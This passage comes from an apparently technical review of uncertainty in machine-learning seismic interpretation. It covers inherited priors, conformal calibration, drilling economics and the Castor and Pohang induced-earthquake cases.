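Kumar and colleagues also state that their ranges apply to separate points, and they claim no coverage for the velocity image as a whole. This is a serious limit for drilling and storage decisions because a storage operator needs the probability that an entire seal will hold.

Calibrated probabilities for individual cells do not determine the probability that a whole seal is sound. Suppose a seal has 100 cells, and a perfectly calibrated model gives each one a 99 per cent probability of being sound. If the cells fail independently, the probability that the whole seal is sound is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. If they fail in ten independent blocks of ten, it is 90 per cent, and if they all fail together, it is 99 per cent. If exactly one cell is always bad, and it is equally likely to be any of the 100, the seal is certain to leak. The map and the reliability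 diagram look the same in all four cases.

A map of point probabilities can also suggest a geology that matches none of the possible interpretations. If a single fault is equally likely to run along either of two lines 200 metres apart, a calibrated map shows 50 per cent along both. Software that keeps everything above 40 per cent then draws two faults, and raising the cutoff to 60 per cent leaves none, although there is exactly one.

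The way around this is to generate many complete models of the subsurface, each with its own consistent set of faults and layers, and put the decision question to each:

P(seal holds) ≈ (number of models in which it holds) / (number of models)

Counting the models in which the whole seal holds takes account of which cells fail together. If the seal holds in 46 of 50 equally likely models, the estimated probability that it holds is 92 per cent, with a sampling error of about 4 percentage points. Detecting rare failures takes many more models. If 1 per cent of the possible geologies leak, a set of 50 models has a 61 per cent chance of including none of them, and it takes about 300 models to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

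Mosser and Zabihi Naeini turned each of three Concrete Dropout runs into a network of connected faults. The networks differed enough that they could change which parts of a reservoir connect. However, the differences came from switching off units in the model, so three similar runs would not show that only one geology fits the data.

Inversion methods can sample the geology more directly. *Uncertainty Quantification in Seismic Inversion Through Integrated Importance Sampling and Ensemble Methods* (Qu, 2024) combines an ensemble with importance sampling, which weights some samples more than others so that a small set can represent the full range. *Structure-aware Bayesian full waveform inversion via diffusion-regularized Stein variational gradient descent* (2026) adjusts 50 velocity models together to fit the recordings, using a prior learned by a diffusion model. In a synthetic test, the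 learned prior brought the average of the 50 models closer to the true velocities and narrowed their range at depths below about 2 kilometres. The versions with and without the learned prior used the same recordings, so the extra certainty came from the prior.

Sampled models need a calibration check too. *Full-waveform variational inference with full common-image gathers and diffusion network* (2025) groups points by predicted uncertainty and compares each group with its actual error. Error rose with predicted uncertainty, which is encouraging, but this tests only single points. To check the probability that a seal holds, researchers would have to compare predictions with outcomes for many whole seals, which they can do with synthetic sites, where they know the answer. *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems* (2025) describes how conformal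 prediction can also target a single quantity calculated from an image. Each calibration example is then a whole site, however, and real sites with known outcomes are even scarcer than test wells.

The samples also cannot include a geology that the prior rules out. *Multi-scale uncertainty quantification in geostatistical seismic inversion* (2018) found that the assumed ranges strongly affected the resulting uncertainty. In its field example, the method could not properly reproduce the shallow part of the impedance logs at two wells, which the study attributes to poorly defined priors. The mismatch with the logs revealed the problem in that case, but *Priors learned from legacy reconstructions inherit undetectable overconfidence* (2026) argues that some errors of this kind cannot be detected in field data.

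## Confidence errors that field measurements cannot reveal

Siahkoohi and Alemohammad prove in *Priors learned from legacy reconstructions inherit undetectable overconfidence* that building a prior by training a generative model on older reconstructions, a common practice, can make a model overconfident without any sign of it in the survey recordings. An archive of these reconstructions is often the only large collection available.

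*OpenSeisML* (Bhar, Erdinc and colleagues, 2026) describes a training set that the team is building from 3D surveys in Britain's National Data Repository, combined with well logs. The surveys are migrated images, so an earlier method has already turned the recordings into a picture. In a first trial with 40 wells, the team's diffusion model generated realistic velocity models. They next plan to train on at least 1,000 logs.

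### What a model learns from old reconstructions

Suppose a survey measures the combined thickness of two sandstone beds but not the thickness of each. The difference in thickness is then a hidden feature, meaning that it can change without changing the recordings. The old method has to supply a value for it, and its designers assumed that equal beds were most likely, so it splits a total of 40 metres into 20 and 20, and 60 metres into 30 and 30.

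An archive of a thousand such results contains information about total thickness, but the two beds are equal in every result. A generative model trained on the archive learns that they are always equal. For a new recording with a total of 50 metres, it predicts 25 metres for each bed with almost no uncertainty, although the lower bed could be 33 metres thick and the upper one 17. Most real archives have this weakness because they keep only one best image per survey.

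An archive could instead keep random samples of the reconstructions that the old method considered possible. This preserves some uncertainty, but only as much as the old method assumed. With a very large archive of this kind, the new model learns the prior

p_new(m) = p₀(m) · average of [ p(d | m) / p₀(d) ]

Here p₀(m) is the old prior for a rock model m, p₀(d) is the probability that the old prior gave to a recording d, and the average runs over the real recordings. The bracket favours rock models that explain the real recordings well, so the new prior improves on the old one for features that the survey measures. But if two rock models would produce the same recordings, the bracket is the same for both and cancels out:

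p_new(m₁) / p_new(m₂) = p₀(m₁) / p₀(m₂)

If the old method assigned beds of equal thickness three times the probability of a certain uneven split of the same total thickness, the new model does too, no matter how many surveys went into the archive.

If a network is trained on one best image per survey, its range for a feature the survey does not measure has, in theory, zero width once the measured features are given. In practice the network blurs its training examples slightly, so the range has some width, but that width depends on the network's design, not on how much the rock varies. Siahkoohi and Alemohammad checked nearly all of their proofs by computer.

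### How far off the ranges can be

Suppose the difference in thickness follows a bell curve whose true standard deviation is s*, while the model inherited a standard deviation of s. If the model has the right average, its range contains the truth with probability

C = 2Φ(z · s / s*) − 1

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, z is 1.645 for a 90 per cent range, s is the standard deviation the old method assumed, and s* is the true one. The range contains the truth with probability 2Φ(z·s/s*) − 1. If s* is 8 metres and s is 4, then z·s/s* is 0.82, Φ is 0.795, and the "90 per cent" range contains the truth only 59 per cent of the time. If s is 2 metres, coverage is 32 per cent.

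If the lower bed is also 8 metres thicker on average than assumed, coverage with the assumed 4-metre variation falls further, from 59 to 40 per cent. An archive of samples doesn't always lead to overconfidence, though, because an old method that assumed too much variation would pass on ranges that are too wide.

### Why more data and the usual checks don't help

Two basins could have the same range of total thicknesses, with beds that are always equally thick in one basin and typically differ by 8 metres in the other. Surveys of both would produce the same pattern of recordings, and so the same archive and trained model. No test based on the recordings could distinguish the basins, so none could show whether the model's range is right. For the same reason, no method that uses only the recordings and the archive can guarantee the coverage of a finite range.

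Developers could use the new model to reconstruct fresh surveys, train again on the results, and repeat. Siahkoohi and Alemohammad prove that, at least when all the quantities involved follow bell curves, the model would approach the truth about the measured features but keep the original assumption about the hidden ones in every round. More surveys can eventually help with a feature that leaves a faint signal, but halving the signal's strength multiplies their estimate of the minimum number needed by 16.

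Simulation-based calibration, a standard check on probabilistic models, misses the error for a different reason. Developers draw a test rock from the model's prior, simulate a recording of it, and have the model produce, say, 99 possible reconstructions. If the software works, the true value is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions when ranked with the 99 reconstructed values. The check can reveal a programming mistake, but if the prior favors nearly equal beds, the test rocks drawn from it also have nearly equal beds, so the model passes.

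Comparing the model's predictions with withheld sound pulses, as Kumar and colleagues did for velocity models, would also not help unless those pulses carried information about the hidden feature. Agreement with a slower, more exact sampling method is not reassuring if both methods use the same prior.

Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, reach a related conclusion about AI reconstructions in general. They prove that a method can transfer a false detail into an image only when the detail is almost invisible in the measurements, and that methods whose answers are too stable or too tightly clustered will inevitably add small false details. They also calculate how large such details can get, but the calculation needs a set of realistic images to start from. If those images came from an archive in which the beds were always equal, the calculation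 would presumably miss uneven beds.

### Tests on groundwater and seismic imaging

Siahkoohi and Alemohammad tested their theory on two simulated problems. In the groundwater problem, a model estimates how easily water flows through rock from water pressure readings at 33 sensors. The rock has 100 unknown values, so the readings cannot determine at least 67 combinations of them. The old method started from the correct prior but kept only its single best estimate, so any overconfidence came from discarding the alternatives rather than from a bad prior.

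For the seismic problem, they took rock structure from Parihaka, a field survey in New Zealand, and simulated recordings with 12 sources and 24 receivers. In this problem, they treated a feature as hidden if its signal energy was below 1 per cent of the median for well-measured features. For each problem, they trained two models with the same design and amount of data, one on the archive and a control on the true rocks. The table gives the share of true values that fell inside the models' 90 per cent ranges.

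| Problem | Features | Model trained on the archive | Control trained on true rocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundwater | Measured | 78% | 85% |
| Groundwater | Hidden | 19% | 89% |
| Seismic | Measured | 95% | 92% |
| Seismic | Almost hidden | 81% | 94% |

The effect is large for groundwater and smaller for seismic data, which fits the theory because the selected seismic features still leave a faint signal. When the researchers picked seismic features at random, the two models were indistinguishable, which links the gap between them to the features that the survey misses. The gap remained when they varied the 1 per cent cutoff across a hundredfold range, though it shrank as they included features with stronger signals.

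The two problems are not strictly comparable. The groundwater ranges take a particular set of readings into account, while the seismic ranges describe the model's predictions before it receives a recording. The groundwater test also used only 24 test rocks per training run, compared with 160 for the seismic test.

The experiments used only synthetic rock models, because the true rock is rarely known in field data. The simulated seismic survey was deliberately sparse and stopped recording after two seconds, so it probably revealed less than a commercial survey would. The experiments are good evidence that the mechanism works as the theory predicts, but they don't show how large the error is in models that companies use.

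### Stating what a survey cannot resolve

A company can identify the hidden features before it trains a model, because they depend only on the physics and the layout of the survey. Software can calculate all of them if the problem is small. For a large problem, engineers can change a feature in a simulation and check whether the simulated recordings change, which takes one run per feature.

They can then report how much of each estimate comes from assumption. In the example with two beds, the data fully measure the total thickness but leave the difference in thickness between the beds fully hidden. The thickness of the lower bed is half the total plus half the difference, so it counts as 50 per cent hidden. A storage operator who plans to inject into the lower bed would want to know this.

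A statement of which ranges come from the prior can't show whether the prior is right. It also depends on the simulation, including the assumed background velocities.

### Widening the range with known truths

To correct the range itself, developers need cases that were not used in the archive and in which the hidden feature is known. They can apply conformal prediction to that feature, using each case as one calibration example. Nine cases are enough for a finite 90 per cent range, because the formula then selects the ninth and largest score. *Conformal Prediction for Spatially Dependent Data via Sequential Whitening* (Sen and Saha, 2026) gives the same minimum. Siahkoohi and Alemohammad say that more than nine are needed, but their formula gives a finite range with nine.

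Nine is a bare minimum, since the single worst case sets the width of the range. The 90 per cent coverage is an average over all the sets of nine a company might have. About 13 per cent of those sets (0.8⁹) would produce ranges that contain fewer than 80 per cent of future values.

In the groundwater test, the corrected ranges contained the true value about as often as they should. This required much wider ranges for the archive-trained model but almost no correction for the control. The amount of widening measures how overconfident the model was.

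Detecting overconfidence in a model can require fewer true values than correcting it. If a hidden feature's standard deviation is twice what the model assumes, seven exact values of the feature give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the error at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The same chance requires 18 values if the standard deviation is 1.5 times what the model assumes, and 91 if it is 1.2 times. These figures assume normal distributions, but they don't depend on how faint the feature's signal is.

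A different kind of measurement can also reveal a hidden feature. Siahkoohi and Alemohammad added six simulated boreholes to the groundwater problem and rebuilt the archive from the sensor and borehole readings together. Of 69 hidden combinations, the six that the boreholes measured regained most of their true variation, and the other 63 barely changed. This is encouraging for projects such as OpenSeisML that include well logs, although the analysis doesn't establish whether a model trained with sparse wells would be well calibrated.

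### Whether wells are a fair sample

The conformal guarantee requires the places where the truth is known to resemble the places where the company will use the model. Wells are the obvious source of known truths, but companies don't choose well locations at random. *Declustering to Correct Sampling Bias*, a geostatistics text, advises readers to assume that all spatial data are biased, and gives examples such as drilling to find the edge of a reservoir or to raise production. *Revisiting the declustering of spatial data with preferential sampling* (2021) warns that such sampling can significantly distort the statistics.

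Choosing sites from the seismic image doesn't necessarily bias the sample of hidden features. If the difference in thickness between the two beds is unrelated to their total thickness, a company that drills only where the total is greatest still gets a fair sample of differences. But the difference and the total are usually related. For example, a thick total might mark an old river channel in which the lower bed is nearly always the thicker one. Companies also rely on nearby wells and regional experience, which may bias the sample if they contain information about the features that the survey misses.

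The resulting error can be as bad as the original. If the difference has a standard deviation of 4 metres at drilled sites and 8 metres at undrilled sites, a 90 per cent range based on many wells contains the true value at only 59 per cent of undrilled sites.

Sen and Saha simulated a similar problem with 100 observations in two distant clusters. When all the calibration points were in one cluster and the target was in the other, standard conformal ranges contained the true value too rarely. Their method uses the correlation between points to correct the ranges and to flag areas where coverage may fail. It needs a good model of that correlation, and they tested it on real data from air pollution, not wells.

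*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) takes another approach, giving more weight to the kinds of known cases that are underrepresented in the sample. If half the wells but only a tenth of the planned storage area lie in old channels, each channel well gets a weight of 0.2 and each other well 1.8. This corrects for differences that the company can measure, but not for a geologist's unrecorded hunch or a type of rock that nobody has drilled.

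Wells used to build the archive don't count as independent checks either, so a project like OpenSeisML would have to keep some wells out of it. A storage operator with only four wells would need to use ground-truth data from other sites and argue that the geology is comparable.

Wells therefore cannot be assumed to be a fair sample, and their results are more useful for detecting overconfidence than for ruling it out. If too many results fall outside the predicted ranges at drilled sites, the ranges are too narrow there. If about as many fall within the ranges as expected, that is weak evidence about the places companies have avoided.

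### Models that learn from the same labels

Labels, like archives, can pass on assumptions. Schaaf and Bond found that the faults students picked in the noisy part of the Gullfaks survey still tended to follow common fault shapes, apparently because the students were guided by their picks in clearer areas nearby. Konuk and Shragge warn that salt labels are also prone to human bias because salt is hard to outline by eye in complex areas.

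Agreement among networks trained on the same picks mainly shows that they learned the same picks. Suppose an interpreter judges doubtful faults correctly 80 per cent of the time. If five such interpreters work independently and all agree on a fault, the chance that they are wrong is about 0.1 per cent, provided that real and false faults are equally common. If five networks faithfully copy one interpreter's picks and all agree, the chance that they are wrong is still 20 per cent.

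An interpreter's consistency is also a poor guide to accuracy. Prabhushankar and colleagues showed the people marking faults some seismic sections more than once without telling them. The geophysicist among them was the most consistent, but the researchers caution that the labels may still be biased. They also scored every model against that geophysicist's picks, so a model that copied the geophysicist's mistakes would score higher than one that corrected them.

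Models from different companies can make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one set of test questions, two language models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. The more accurate models had more errors in common. Language models differ greatly from fault detectors, but the result is a reason not to treat the outputs of two vendors' software as independent interpretations.

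Mistakes in labels are easier to expose than an inherited prior because the seismic recordings may contain evidence against them. An interpreter who has not seen the earlier picks might notice that evidence, and a core can show whether a label is right where a well passes through the rock, as it did in the Johan Sverdrup field. A company that wants a useful second opinion should therefore look for a model trained on separate picks, preferably made by interpreters who had different data.

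## Turning an interpretation into a drilling or injection decision

Suppose an oil company can drill a prospect for $60 million, and a discovery there would be worth $360 million before subtracting the cost of the well. If p is the chance of a discovery, the expected value of drilling, in millions of dollars, is

360p − 60

The company breaks even when p is 60/360, or 16.7 per cent. If its interpretation model gives a 30 per cent chance, the company expects to gain $48 million. If the true chance is 12 per cent, it loses an average of $17 million each time it drills a prospect like this.

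A wrong probability changes the decision only if it and the true probability are on opposite sides of the break-even point. If the stated chance is 60 per cent and the true chance is 40 per cent, drilling is still the right decision, but the company gains an average of $84 million instead of the expected $156 million. An average calibration score such as the ECE doesn't show whether a model's errors fall near the break-even point, so a company should check the model's record there separately.

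The break-even point changes if the company misjudges the size of a discovery. Norwegian operators overestimated oil finds by a factor of 1.4 in 2007–16. If value rises in proportion to size, the same error here would reduce the discovery's value to $257 million and raise the break-even point to 23 per cent. A prospect with a 20 per cent chance of success would then lose $9 million on average instead of gaining $12 million.

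### What a check is worth

A company can often buy more information before it drills, for example by reprocessing its seismic data. No test can be worth more than perfect information, which would tell the company the outcome beforehand. It would then drill only when there was something to find, for an expected profit of 300p. Above the break-even point it would have drilled anyway, so perfect information adds

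300p − (360p − 60) = 60(1 − p)

This is the cost of the well times the chance that it is dry. Below the break-even point, the company would not have drilled, so perfect information adds the full 300p.

| Chance of a discovery | Expected value of drilling | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −$53 million | $6 million |
| 12% | −$17 million | $36 million |
| 16.7% | 0 | $50 million |
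| 30% | $48 million | $42 million |
| 70% | $192 million | $18 million |
| 95% | $282 million | $3 million |

Perfect information is worth most when the chance of success is at the break-even point, and little when it is near 0 or 100 per cent. A model that pushes its probabilities towards those extremes therefore makes checking look like a waste of money. If the model puts the chance of success at 95 per cent, the company will refuse a $5 million test. If the true chance is 70 per cent, that test might have paid for itself. Chances this high are unusual for wildcats, but the same calculation applies to a well beside a producing field.

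Whether the test is worth buying depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose it gives a warning for 80 per cent of dry prospects and 2 per cent of good ones. If the true chance of a discovery is 70 per cent, a warning lowers it to about 6 per cent, and the company should not drill. Acting on the warnings saves an average of $14.4 million in dry wells and gives up $4.2 million in missed discoveries, so the test is worth $10.2 million, about twice its cost. If it gave a false warning for 5 per cent of good prospects, it would be worth only $3.9 million, less than its cost, and the company should not buy it.

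A company that starts by assuming a 95 per cent chance of a discovery would still calculate a 32 per cent chance after a warning from the better test, and would drill anyway. The test would be worth nothing to the company because neither result would change its decision.

### Choosing the best-looking prospect

When a company chooses among many prospects, the one with the highest estimate probably ranks first partly because of a favourable error, even if the company's estimates are right on average. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, a name that the blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) traces to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler.

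*Correction to The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives revised results for a simulated choice among three options, where each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the options are equally good, the highest estimate is 0.85 too high on average. If their true values are one unit apart, the best option has the highest estimate 73 per cent of the time, and the highest estimate is still 0.54 too high on average. The original paper understated this last figure as 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation. If a company's estimates have errors with a standard deviation of $50 million, the prospect it chooses from three equally good ones will be worth, on average, about $42 million less than estimated.

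The remedy is to pull each estimate back towards the average for prospects of its kind:

corrected value = m + w · (estimate − m), with w = s² / (s² + e²)

Here m is the average true value of such prospects, s is the standard deviation of their true values, and e is the standard deviation of the errors in the estimates. If m is $100 million and s and e are both $40 million, w is one half. An estimate of $180 million then becomes $140 million.

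The correction can change which prospect ranks first. Suppose a frontier prospect has an estimate of 180 and errors twice as large as the true spread, so w is 0.2. A well-studied prospect has an estimate of 150 and errors half as large as the true spread, so w is 0.8. The corrected values are 116 and 140, so the company should prefer the well-studied prospect.

Overconfidence weakens this remedy. Suppose a company takes e from the model's own range, which is too narrow, and gets $10 million when the true figure is $40 million. It will then calculate a w of 0.94 and cut the $180 million estimate only to $175 million.

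Software can screen thousands of prospects, far more than geologists could assess by hand. The highest estimate in a long list contains more error than the highest in a short one. The table uses the same averages and spreads as above and assumes bell curves and independent errors.

| Prospects screened | Average of the highest estimate | Average true value of that prospect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $187 million | $144 million |
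| 100 | $242 million | $171 million |
| 1,000 | $283 million | $192 million |
| 10,000 | $318 million | $209 million |

Screening more prospects still leads to a better choice. But the gap between the chosen prospect's estimated and actual value grows from $43 million with ten prospects to $109 million with ten thousand, so a correction that worked for ten is too small for ten thousand. A long list is also likely to include some rock unlike anything in the training data. The model's errors are largest there, and large errors are the most likely to put a prospect at the top.

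### When one model assesses every prospect

Companies rely on errors in their estimates averaging out across many wells, but the errors may not average out if the same model is used for every prospect. Suppose a company drills 20 prospects, each with a stated 30 per cent chance of success. The programme costs $1.2 billion and makes money if at least four wells succeed.

If the model's errors are independent, each prospect's true chance of success might be 12 per cent or 48 per cent, at random. The company then has an 11 per cent chance of losing money on the whole programme. But if one mistaken assumption, such as a prior that favours gas over water, affects every prospect, the true chance is equally likely to be 12 per cent for all 20 or 48 per cent for all 20. The expected profit is still $960 million, but the chance of a loss rises to 39 per cent.

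Shared errors also change what the company should learn from a dry well. Four dry wells in a row are just bad luck if the errors are independent, and the fifth prospect still has a 30 per cent chance of success. With a shared error, the four dry wells are strong evidence that the model is too optimistic everywhere, and the fifth prospect's chance falls to 16 per cent, just below the break-even point. A company that drills all its wells at once can't use the early results to decide whether to drill the rest.

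The same problem can arise across companies that license the same model. Each might take its rivals' interest in a basin as confirmation of its own judgement, when they are all looking at the same output.

### Castor

People, not machine-learning models, made the judgements at Castor in Spain and Pohang in South Korea. Both projects injected fluid near faults, though not to store carbon dioxide. The consequences show how much damage can result when people underestimate a fault or don't know it is there.

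The company Escal UGS converted Castor, an abandoned oilfield 22 kilometres offshore, into a store for natural gas. Escal intended it to cover 30 per cent of Spain's daily gas consumption. According to the Ministerio de Energía, Turismo y Agenda Digital's *El Gobierno no reabrirá el almacén de gas Castor* (2017), earthquakes began on 5 September 2013, while Escal was still testing the site and injecting cushion gas, which stays in a store to maintain pressure. The order to stop came on 17 September, but the earthquakes continued until 4 October.

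The government commissioned a study from MIT and Harvard. Juanes, Castiñeira and colleagues (2017), in *Coupled Flow and Geomechanical Modeling, and Assessment of Induced Seismicity*, calculated how injection had changed the stress on the nearby faults. The usual measure is the change in Coulomb stress:

ΔCFF = Δτ + μ(Δp − Δσ)

τ is the stress that pushes the two sides of the fault past each other, μ is friction, p is the fluid pressure in the fault and σ is the stress that clamps it shut. A positive change brings the fault closer to slipping. On the Amposta fault, beside the store, the change reached about 0.5 megapascals. With a typical friction of 0.6, a rise of about 8 bar in fluid pressure would be enough to cause this on its own. The study puts the level at which faults become risky at 0.01 to 0.1 megapascals, and perhaps lower.

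The six largest earthquakes, of magnitude 3.8 to 4.3, all came after injection stopped. Juanes and colleagues warned that if the area's fault system ruptured completely, it could produce an earthquake of magnitude 6.8 or more. The government decided never to open the store.

Researchers disagree about whether anyone could have foreseen the earthquakes. Juanes and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect that a study using the industry's standard methods would have reached their conclusions before injection. Vilarrasa, De Simone and colleagues (2022) conclude that the earthquakes were avoidable, because an analysis of fault stability shows the high risk. Both teams had the benefit of hindsight, but the Amposta fault bounds the storage rock, so it was not an obscure feature.

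The two teams also differ on which fault caused the largest earthquakes. Juanes and colleagues place them on the Amposta fault system. In *Unravelling the causes of the seismicity induced by underground gas storage*, Vilarrasa's team argues that the Amposta fault crept without shaking, and that this creep triggered an unmapped fault in the basement rock, 5 to 10 kilometres down. Better mapping might have helped identify such a deep fault if the survey recorded any trace of it, but it would not have been enough for the Amposta fault, because even a perfect map doesn't show how close a fault is to slipping.

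The public has paid most of the bill. *La factura para el Estado por clausurar el fallido almacén de gas* (Cruz Peña, 2026) puts the cost of closing the site at €330 million and the compensation to companies at €1,350 million, nearly €1,700 million in all. *El fiasco del Castor supera ja els 2.100 milions de diners públics* (Diari La Veu del País Valencià, 2026) gives a total above €2,100 million, so the two counts probably include different items. *Qué supone la sentencia del Castor* (Qué!, 2026) reports that Spain's Supreme Court confirmed in October that Escal must return €209.7 million, including interest.

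### Pohang

The Pohang project injected water at high pressure to open fractures in hot rock for geothermal power. In Stanford News' *Lessons from Pohang*, the geophysicist William Ellsworth explains that one well worked as planned, but the other crossed an unknown fault. Water entered the fault and made it easier to move. Small earthquakes continued for weeks after the operators stopped or slowed the pumps, and grew larger over time. Ellsworth argues that the operators should have recognised from this that a small push could set off a strong earthquake. A magnitude 5.4 earthquake struck on 15 November 2017.

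The Korean courts have not settled who was at fault. Choi (2026), in *포항시, 촉발지진 대법원 상고심 총력전…인과관계·국가 책임 규명에 사활*, reports that a court awarded residents 2 to 3 million won each in November 2023, but that they lost on appeal in May 2025 because the court found too little proof of causation or negligence. Their case is now before the Supreme Court. In July 2026 a criminal court acquitted all five defendants connected with the project, and prosecutors have appealed. According to the prosecutors, cited in Lee (2026), *‘포항촉발지진 관계자 5명 무죄' 불복한 검찰*, the court accepted that injection triggered the earthquake but found no breach of the duty of care.

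A civil court in Seoul was stricter with the project's supervisors, holding two public research bodies jointly liable and setting the share at 30 per cent, as Park (2026) reports in *'포항지진' 관리·감독한 에기평·지질연도 배상책임*. That judgment is also under appeal.

The main error at Pohang before drilling was the failure to identify a fault. Once the earthquakes began, the operators had new evidence about the rock, and the dispute is largely about how they should have responded to it. An interpretation made before drilling, whether by a person or a model, needs to stay open to correction from such evidence.

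### Evidence from machine-guided decisions

The losses from overconfident models in the drilling example were calculated, not observed in real wells. The model tests in earlier sections don't measure such losses either, because they score only a map, a log or a forecast, not the decision based on it. A more accurate fault map may lead to a better well, or it may make no difference because the company would have drilled in the same place anyway.

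Some companies now plan to base their exploration on these models. Offshore Engineer's *TGS, Galdor Partner on AI-Driven North Sea Exploration* (2026) describes an agreement that gives Galdor Exploration, a Norwegian start-up, access to TGS's data and its foundation model for seismic images. Galdor wants to find prospects that conventional methods have overlooked or underestimated. A good model could add the most at these prospects. But selecting them means selecting places where the model disagrees with earlier interpreters, and some will be selected only because the model is wrong.

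A discovery at a prospect the model favoured would be weak evidence that the model helps, since about half of Norwegian wildcat wells succeed without a model. Judging whether it helps would require the results from all the prospects it favoured and some idea of what the company would have drilled otherwise.

### Correcting forecasts with past errors

The best evidence for a remedy comes from production forecasts. In *Debiasing probabilistic oil production forecasts*, Nesvold and Bratvold (2022) studied 71 Norwegian fields where operators' forecasts had proved both optimistic and overconfident. Over the first five years, production fell about 20 per cent short of the mean forecast. With output discounted at 8 per cent a year, the median field produced less than three-quarters of the mean forecast over its first four years, which was close to the operators' low case.

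The simplest correction is to ignore the operators' ranges and multiply their mean forecast by separate factors to get a new mean, a low estimate and a high estimate. For the second to fifth years, the factors are 0.7 to 0.9 for the mean, about 0.3 for the low estimate and 1.1 to 1.3 for the high estimate. A mean forecast of 100 million barrels becomes 70 to 90 million, with a low estimate of about 30 million and a high estimate of 110 to 130 million.

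Nesvold and Bratvold fitted the factors to nine-tenths of the fields, tested them on the rest, and repeated this ten times. In these tests the corrected forecasts were right on average, and their ranges contained about the right share of outcomes. A version that also used the operators' low and high estimates did no better, so those estimates seem to have added almost nothing. *The Outside View* (2020), a master's thesis on 51 Norwegian fields, found that including the low and high estimates made the correction slightly less effective, though its data probably overlap with the larger study's.

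Past errors are a less reliable guide when conditions change. Factors fitted to fields that started production in 1995–2013 did not correct forecasts enough for fields that started in 2014–20, because the forecasts had become more overoptimistic. Output still fell well short of the corrected mean, although the forecast ranges improved considerably.

An exploration company could treat a model's probabilities in the same way. Suppose the model gave about a 30 per cent chance to 40 prospects that have since been drilled, and 8 were discoveries. The corrected chance is 20 per cent, and the expected value of the next well drops from $48 million to $12 million. But with only 40 wells, the true rate could be from about 9 to 36 per cent, which includes the break-even point. The record is also useful only if the model and the geology are much the same as before, and developers may replace a model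 long before 40 of its prospects have been drilled.

Narrow ranges cost money even when the outcome is better than expected. Nesvold and Bratvold point out that companies don't pay for pipes and processing capacity they don't expect to use, so a field that could produce more than the high estimate may lack the capacity to do so.

### Committing in stages

A company can also limit the damage from a wrong interpretation by delaying the expensive part of the decision. In the drilling example, the $360 million for a discovery might be an average of two cases. Half of the discoveries are large and worth $1 billion after development, and half are small and lose $280 million if developed. An appraisal well that shows whether a discovery is large or small lets the company avoid developing the small ones, which saves $140 million on average, so the well is worth drilling if it costs $60 million. A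 company that is 90 per cent sure the field is large would value the same information at only $28 million, so it would skip the well and go straight to development.

For injection, Juanes and colleagues recommend increasing the rate slowly, in phases. After each phase, the operator would analyse the pressure and any earthquakes, then update its model of the rock. They also call for seismic stations on the seabed near the site and a protocol agreed in advance for responding to earthquakes, such as a traffic-light system. These precautions are sensible, but nobody has tested them at Castor because the store never reopened.

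Injecting in phases can't make every site safe. In the Castor simulations, slower injection reduced the stress on the faults but left it high enough to risk earthquakes. A full cycle of injecting gas, recovering it and injecting again roughly doubled the maximum change in stress on the Amposta fault. An operator that saw no earthquakes during a small first phase could therefore still have had them later.

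A stop rule that halts injection only after a damaging earthquake would not have prevented the largest earthquakes at Castor, which came after injection had stopped. At Pohang, the useful signal was that the earthquakes were getting larger, and a rule that compares each earthquake with a fixed limit can miss such a trend until it is too late.

### The cost of too much caution

A stop rule can also end a good project. In the programme of 20 wells, the company might decide to give up if the first four are dry, because the expected value of the fifth is then just below break-even. If the true chance of success is 12 per cent for every well, this happens 60 per cent of the time and avoids an average loss of $269 million on the other 16 wells. If the true chance is 48 per cent for every well, the first four are still dry 7 per cent of the time, and the company gives up wells worth an average of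 $1.8 billion in total. If the two cases are equally likely, the rule gains only about $15 million per programme compared with drilling all 20 wells. Waiting for six dry wells gains about $39 million, because each extra well also tests the model.

An overconfident model can also make a company too cautious. If the model gives a prospect an 8 per cent chance of success when the true chance is 25 per cent, the company rejects a well worth $30 million on average. Requiring a stated chance of at least 30 per cent, to allow for the model's errors, would reject every prospect whose chance is correctly estimated at 25 per cent. Correcting the probability and then applying the usual break-even point is better than adding a margin to an unchecked estimate.

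Corrections can also go too far. Nesvold and Bratvold compared small and large fields and found that the forecast based on the average production curve of abandoned fields was slightly too pessimistic for the large ones. A company that applied this forecast without checking it might turn down a sound project.

Rejecting a good storage site means that the carbon dioxide goes elsewhere or into the air. In a statement from IDAEA-CSIC, a Spanish environmental research institute, Vilarrasa similarly argues that combining measurements of pressure, deformation and small earthquakes with suitable physical models could have made the earthquakes at Castor manageable and saved the project. This is harder to verify than the claim that the risk was foreseeable, because nobody will operate the site again.

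Companies rarely find out when they have been too cautious, because a rejected prospect produces no result unless someone else drills it. Dry wells are expensive and visible, and a company that adjusts its model only after them will tend to make it more pessimistic over time. Companies could correct some of this bias at little cost by keeping the model's predictions for rejected prospects and comparing them with the results when another company later drills there.

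## Review inside companies and the rules of regulators

Before a company drills a well or applies for a storage permit, someone other than the interpreter normally checks the interpretation. When a model made the map, the reviewer receives a finished picture of the whole survey, often with hundreds of faults. An accuracy score doesn't show how far to trust it at one location. The reviewer also needs to know:

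- where the training data came from, and how that rock and survey differ from the ones under review
- how the model did in blind tests on wells or surveys
- which other interpretations fit the data about as well, and whether any of them would change the decision
- which features the survey cannot resolve, so that the estimate rests on an assumption

Few reviewers have time to check every fault. Suppose a network maps 300 faults, 27 of them wrongly, and the reviewer checks 30 at random. The chance that all 30 are correct is about 1 in 20. A random sample is good for estimating the error rate, but it can easily miss a fault that would change the decision, such as one between a planned well and the rest of the field. The reviewer should also check every fault of that kind.

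### Anchoring on a finished map

Psychologists call the influence of a first answer on later judgements "anchoring". It affects seismic interpretation even when people work without AI. In *Fault interpretation in seismic reflection data* (2019), Alcalde, Bond and colleagues gave 161 people the same seismic section on paper, stretched vertically by one of two amounts, and asked them to draw the faults and a layer that the faults had displaced. Participants settled early on one of three ideas of the structure, and that idea affected their drawings more than the stretching did.

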